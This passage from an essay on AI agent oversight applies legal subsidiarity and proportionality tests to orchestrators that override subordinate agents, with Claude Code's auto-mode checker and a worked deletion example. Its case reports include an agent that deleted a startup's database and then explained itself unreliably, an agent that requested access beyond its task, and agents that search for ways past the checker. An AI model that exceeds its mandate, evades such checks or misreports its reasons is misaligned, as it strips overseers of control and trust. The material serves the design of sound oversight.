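Once the limits are clear, the missing tool results matter more. A rule that the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs is of little use to a checker that has a job's number but not its owner. Yang and colleagues ran a version of the check with nine models. The checkers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they had the limits but not the tool results, and 4% when they had both. Anthropic withholds the results mainly to protect against hostile instructions planted in them, and this test included no such instructions, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. A program that looks up the owner and passes only that fact to the checker might provide most of the benefit with less risk.

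### Changes since October 2026

In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code started in auto mode by default only on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would do the same on those plans. By late November, new interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations under American health-privacy rules.

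Anthropic has moved the decision back to people for one kind of action, deleting a critical folder such as the user's whole home directory. In September the checker still made that decision. Current versions of Claude Code ask the user by default, and refuse the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. The agent then continues with other work. The rule applies only to deletion commands that Claude Code recognises on the user's own computer, so it wouldn't cover a request to a hosting company, like the one at PocketOS.

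Two other details differ from the March design. The reason given for a refusal is now usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which gives the agent less help in finding an acceptable alternative. Claude Code also no longer ends an unattended run that reaches the limit of three or twenty refusals. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, so nothing stops an agent that keeps looking for a way past the checker.

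Anthropic is also moving the check from the user's copy of Claude Code to its own servers. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. The error rates from March and August predate this change, and the November retest used the check on the user's side, so no published figure measures the server version that many users now have.

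## Criteria for overriding, drawn from the cases

The rulings and experiments suggest seven questions for an orchestrator considering an override. Neither the judges nor the researchers proposed this list. It applies the judges' reasoning to agents by analogy and uses the experiments to correct that reasoning where agents differ from governments.

1. Does the action go beyond the agent's mandate or break a fixed prohibition? Either is reason enough to step in.
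2. If it does neither, can the agent put the problem right itself before it does harm? If so, leave the agent alone.
3. Would the orchestrator do better, because the action affects other agents or because it has facts the agent lacks?
4. Does this kind of intervention work on this agent?
5. Is there a milder intervention that would do about as well?
6. Does the expected gain exceed the disruption?
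7. Can the agent answer the objection first, and has the orchestrator recorded its reason?

If an agent is about to take an irreversible action, the orchestrator should first hold the command, as an overseer could have done at PocketOS, and then work through the seven questions. Operators can settle some of these questions before a run starts by building prohibitions into the software and testing each intervention in a pilot.

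### Whether to step in at all

The first criterion is the agent's mandate, because an agent has no claim to a decision it was never given. An orchestrator can also check the mandate without predicting harm. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Comparing the request with the role was enough to catch the mistake.

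The orchestrator has to compare the mandate with what an action does, however the command is worded. Anthropic instructs its checker to treat several linked commands as one action and to judge the contents of a script the agent has written and wants to run. Otherwise an agent could put a forbidden deletion in a file with a harmless name.

An action outside the mandate can be trivial, and then a warning is enough, as when the coding agent corrects a typo on a page nobody asked it to edit. The orchestrator should block an action automatically only when a fixed prohibition covers it, so these prohibitions should be limited to actions that would be wrong in nearly every case, such as sending passwords outside the company. If the request leaves the mandate unclear, as in the stress test of auto mode, the orchestrator should ask the user what the limit is.

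Under the first half of the EU's subsidiarity test, the orchestrator checks whether the agent can fix the problem itself. Agents that operated websites and office software corrected about half of their own errors, so an error alone is a poor reason to step in. The orchestrator should decide what counts as good enough before it considers how well it could do the job itself. If the discount code has to pass its tests by Friday, an agent that will have it passing by Thursday is doing enough, even if the orchestrator would write neater code.

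The second half of the EU test is whether the higher level would do better. In the roaming case, the Community had good reason to cap wholesale prices because the British regulator had no power over what a Spanish network charged. An orchestrator has a similar reason to override when one agent's edit will break another's work, or when it alone knows about the weekend sale. Its authority doesn't show that its judgment is better, particularly if it runs on the same model as its agents. If neither the agent nor the orchestrator can solve the problem, the orchestrator should report the task as unfinished or escalate rather than take over.

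### Choosing the response

An orchestrator with good grounds to step in still needs an intervention that works. A better detector doesn't provide one, because even a perfect ranking of runs wouldn't show how an agent responds to correction. Vasudev and colleagues also trained larger critics, and the best one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) ranked runs slightly worse than the one with 0.6 billion, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.94. They attribute this to limited training data.

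The operator therefore needs to pilot each intervention with each agent. Without a pilot, a brief hold is probably the safest choice, because the agent can resume where it stopped if the action turns out to be sound. A warning may be riskier because it stays in the agent's context and can mislead it, as in the Writer experiment.

The search for a milder intervention comes from the pharmacy judgment. Bank Mellat shows its limit, since excluding a single bank was mild but achieved little. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis in computer science, gives a more precise idea of a mild correction. It describes a program that repairs a set of rules when it conflicts with higher-level ones, looking for the smallest changes that remove the conflict and keeping the rules as close as possible to what their designer intended. An orchestrator could correct a plan in the same way. If the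 coding agent's edit would make gift vouchers expire, the orchestrator can ask the agent to add one condition instead of producing a new design.

When weighing gain against disruption, the orchestrator should credit an intervention only with the harm it would prevent. Lord Reed's version of the proportionality test, quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog (2013), likewise counts the importance of the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". Protecting a company's records is very important, but a warning that the agent will probably ignore does little to protect them. The disruption includes any sound work the intervention spoils, the delay, and the attention the orchestrator takes away from other agents.

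### Hearing the agent and recording the reason

The hearing comes last because an agent can't answer an objection until the orchestrator has formed one. The orchestrator should state what it intends to do and why, as the Treasury should have done with Bank Mellat, and ask what it has overlooked. The answer may show that the agent is already dealing with the problem. The orchestrator can skip the hearing if an answer would come too late and the action can't be paused. It should then record why, as the European Commission must explain itself when urgency prevents it from consulting.

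A useful record contains the evidence, the deciding reason, and the agent's work before correction. The orchestrator should write it before seeing the result, because an explanation written afterward, like the PocketOS agent's, may not give the actual reason for the decision.

Protocol No 2, in the Official Journal of the European Union, also requires the Commission to report every year on how it has applied subsidiarity and proportionality. An operator could review an orchestrator's overrides in the same way. The operator could see from the record which overridden runs succeeded, but would need replays or comparison runs to learn how many would have succeeded without the override.

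### When to pass the decision to a person

The orchestrator should escalate when the right answer depends on something only a person can supply, such as the shop owner's preferences, her consent to new access, or a fact about an irreversible action that neither agent can find. Repeated refusals are another reason to escalate.

An orchestrator is a poor judge of its own plan. If it left the weekend sale out of its instructions, it may overlook the sale again when it checks the agents' work. Britain's Parliament was also poorly placed to judge a rule on political advertising, though for a different reason, since its members could benefit from the rule.

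Several signs suggest that the orchestrator's plan is at fault. Agents may get stuck on the same obstacle, or ask something that their instructions should have answered. Two agents may follow their instructions correctly and produce conflicting results. An agent may object to the instruction itself. Overriding the agents in these cases would enforce the orchestrator's mistake.

The orchestrator can first reread the user's request, or give the request and the plan to an agent that didn't help write the plan. If the request settles the matter, the orchestrator corrects the plan and tells the other agents. If it doesn't, or if the correction would drop something the user asked for, the user has to decide. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, which suggests that people give plans more thought.

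The message to the user should set out the choice, the evidence on each side, and what will happen if nobody replies. The orchestrator should wait for an answer before taking an irreversible action, but for a reversible one it can say which option it has chosen and carry on.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent clearing out old test data is about to delete a table that it takes for test data, but there is a 2% chance that the table is live. Finishing the job has a value of 10, and losing live data has a value of -1,000. All these figures are invented.

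The deletion is within the mandate if the agent is right about the table, so the mandate doesn't settle the matter. The agent can't restore the table afterwards. The orchestrator can look it up in the hosting company's records, so it has something to contribute. It has four options:

- **Let the agent continue.** The expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2.
- **Pause and verify.** The check costs 1 and catches 95% of mistakes. The value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 1 = 7.8.
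- **Take over.** This costs 3 and catches the same 95%, but it spoils 20% of the runs that would have gone well. The value is 0.98 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 3 = 3.84.
- **Stop the agent.** Nothing is gained or lost, so the value is 0.

The calculation assumes that the check never blocks a sound deletion. When the check catches a mistake, the result counts as 0, because the data survives but the job isn't done.

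All three interventions are better than letting the agent continue, so the orchestrator has to compare them with each other. Verifying is the best. Taking over catches no more mistakes than verifying and does more damage. Stopping removes all the risk, but the expected loss after verification is only 1 (0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000). To avoid that loss and having to run the check, the orchestrator would give up work worth 9.8.

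Now suppose a backup reduces the loss from 1,000 to 20:

| Response | No backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | −10.2 | 9.4 |
| Pause and verify | 7.8 | 8.78 |
| Take over | 3.84 | 4.82 |
| Stop the agent | 0 | 0 |

With a backup, the orchestrator should leave the agent alone. Verifying is worthwhile only if the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost of 1. For a loss of *L*, this means 0.02 × 0.95 × *L* > 1, so the break-even loss is about 53.

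However, the backup has to survive the deletion. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so a single command deleted both. If the backup has a 5% chance of being deleted with the table, the expected loss is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69. That is above 53, so verifying becomes the best choice again.

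Without a backup, the orchestrator doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk, because verifying is better than continuing whenever the chance that the table is live exceeds about 1 in 950. But at a risk of 2%, the check must catch at least 56% of mistakes to be better than stopping the agent. If the orchestrator only asked the agent whether it was sure, and this caught 30% of mistakes at the same cost, the value would be −5.2.

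A larger loss can justify taking up a person's time. Suppose that taking up the owner's time counts as a loss of 4, and that asking her catches 99.5% of mistakes. For a loss of 1,000, asking her is worth 5.7, less than the automatic check is worth. Once the loss exceeds about 3,300, asking her is the better choice.

### When to believe an agent's reasons

The cases differ in how much weight they give a decision-maker's reasons. The European Court of Human Rights gave Britain credit for examining its advertising ban carefully, while Claude Code hides an agent's explanations from the checker. The difference makes sense because critics could challenge Britain's reasons in Parliament and in court, whereas an agent's explanation has usually not been challenged in this way.

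An orchestrator that hears the agent first therefore needs some protection against a persuasive answer. It can treat admissions and assurances differently. If the agent admits that it guessed which environment a table belongs to, that is enough to justify a hold, but if it says the table is test data, the orchestrator should check that claim. The results from POrchestra also favour asking for evidence.

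Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. A checker that sees only actions can stop a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasons, and a separate monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless.

Sometimes nobody can verify an agent's claim. Suppose a coding agent says that an odd-looking edit prevents a rare fault, but no test can reproduce the fault. The orchestrator has to either trust the explanation or disregard it. It can reasonably let the edit stand, because someone can undo it later. If an action is irreversible and serious, the orchestrator should escalate.

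### Whether the lower level has a claim of its own

States and local communities have a claim to govern themselves that doesn't depend on governing well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal to distinguish two sides of subsidiarity. The first, efficient allocation, places each decision at the lowest level that can make it effectively. The second, self-determination, treats local government as valuable in itself, so a community may keep a decision even if a higher level would make it better.

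Rost examines a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited authority over human institutions. He argues that efficient allocation gives those institutions little protection, because an authority that is better at everything can always show that the lower level is falling short. That is true only if "falling short" means doing worse than the higher level would. A fixed standard for adequate performance protects the lower level better, although whoever sets the standard can also raise it.

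The seven criteria are based only on allocation and leave open whether any claim to self-determination extends to agents. If it did, a slightly better result would no longer be enough to justify an override.

*Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) applies the principle to technology, with people as the lower level. It argues that control of digital spaces should lie at the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary, to recover personal autonomy from large technology companies. In a team of agents, the people with a claim to decide for themselves are the users, who are above the orchestrator. Their claim is a reason to pass some decisions up to them, but not to leave decisions with a subordinate agent.

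Without a claim to self-determination, only practical costs stand in the way of an orchestrator that takes over more and more. These include its limited attention and the local detail it loses. Rost describes how a capable higher level expands:

- Lower levels hand over further tasks because it did well with the first ones. An operator might let an orchestrator approve more actions for the same reason.
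- It exceeds its mandate in a crisis, and its success makes people willing to approve this afterwards. An orchestrator's emergency hold might likewise become permanent.
- Most problems affect other areas, so it can nearly always argue that coordination requires it to act. An orchestrator could cite effects on other agents to justify almost any override.

Rost suggests firm limits on delegation, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes over boundaries. In a simpler version, an operator could let a hold expire unless the orchestrator finds more evidence, and could have a separate checker decide whether a supposed effect on other agents is real.

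### Deciding during the run and reviewing afterwards

Courts mostly review past decisions. The UK Supreme Court ruled on the Bank Mellat order more than three years after the Treasury made it, and had heard both sides. An orchestrator acts during the run, with incomplete evidence and sometimes only seconds to decide. If it waits for the proof a court would want, the deletion it could have stopped may already have happened.

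A person who reviews the orchestrator's overrides afterwards is in a position more like a court's. The reviewer can take time, compare accounts and consider whether the orchestrator's reasons were good enough given what it knew. King designed his framework, PARAGon, so that lawmakers can test a draft law before they enact it and a court can test the law afterwards by the same reasoning. If both start from the same rules and interpretations, the lawmakers can predict the court's verdict. An orchestrator and its reviewer could likewise share written criteria, so that the orchestrator can predict how the reviewer will judge an override.

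PARAGon uses rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". In one of King's examples, storing records of people's communications counts as storing personal data, and storing personal data without consent counts as processing it unfairly. A law that makes companies store such records without consent therefore conflicts with a charter that requires fair processing, even if the charter never mentions communications records. Similar rules could help an orchestrator apply a mandate. For example, deleting a table counts as deleting customer records if the table is live, and a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval.

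This is a formal treatment of compliance, but King writes that subsidiarity itself "has not been formalised". To formalise it, someone would first have to measure how abstract the higher level's rules are, how much the local systems differ, and how well each can use its local knowledge. Agents may not coordinate if their instructions are too abstract, and they can't use what they know if the instructions are too detailed.

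An operator could measure some of this by giving agents the same task with loose and with detailed instructions. It is harder to measure how abstract an instruction is. Counting the ways to comply with it is unreliable because, as King points out, the count depends on the concepts used to describe them. Another difficulty is that the higher level has to judge whether the lower level has useful knowledge without knowing what that knowledge is. The orchestrator has this problem with the gift-voucher page, which only the coding agent has read.

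King also thinks overriding local rules violates subsidiarity, and prefers to guide local lawmakers with abstract rules. The EU's less strict test suits agents better, because guidance alone would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion in time.

### Whether a cost-benefit calculation would be enough

One objection is that the legal principles add nothing to a cost-benefit calculation. The orchestrator could estimate the value of each response and choose the highest, as the best controller built by Zhang and colleagues does. In the deletion example, the arithmetic was enough to identify the best response. Legal standards can even mislead, since the pharmacy judgment required a highly probable danger and a 2% risk would not have qualified.

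Much of this is right. If the orchestrator has reliable figures for every response, legal categories can't improve on them. The questions about self-correction, milder measures and disruption are then mainly a reminder of which figures it needs.

Zhang and colleagues provide a way to assess such a list. They call a summary of a situation sufficient if it never groups cases that need different responses. A list that omits whether a backup exists isn't sufficient, because the orchestrator should verify the deletion if there is no backup and allow it if there is one. They measure the resulting loss by comparing the value of deciding from the summary with that of deciding with full information.

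Suppose half of all such tables have a reliable backup. An orchestrator that knows which ones do can achieve an average value of 8.6, halfway between 7.8 and 9.4. One that doesn't know should verify every deletion, for an average value of 8.29. Finding out about the backup therefore adds at most 0.31. If doing so would lose more value than that, the orchestrator should just verify the deletion.

But the calculation can't determine whose values to use. Someone has to decide that losing the data is a hundred times as bad as finishing the job is good, and in the online shop that is the owner's decision. The mandate, the fixed prohibitions and the rules on escalation protect her right to make it. A broader calculation could count ignoring her wishes as a harm, but the orchestrator would then be estimating how far it may disregard the person it works for.

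The orchestrator's estimates may also be wrong or biased. Suppose the agent wrongly insists that the table is test data, and the orchestrator lowers its estimate of the risk from 2% to 0.1%. Without a backup, continuing is now worth 8.99 and verifying 8.94, so the orchestrator skips the check on the agent's word alone. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it kept describing real systems as simulated.

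A rule that every deletion must first pass an independent check would prevent this. It would also cause some unnecessary checks, each of which loses 0.62 when a reliable backup exists. A recorded reason offers weaker protection, because a reviewer may not ask where the 0.1% came from until the data is gone.
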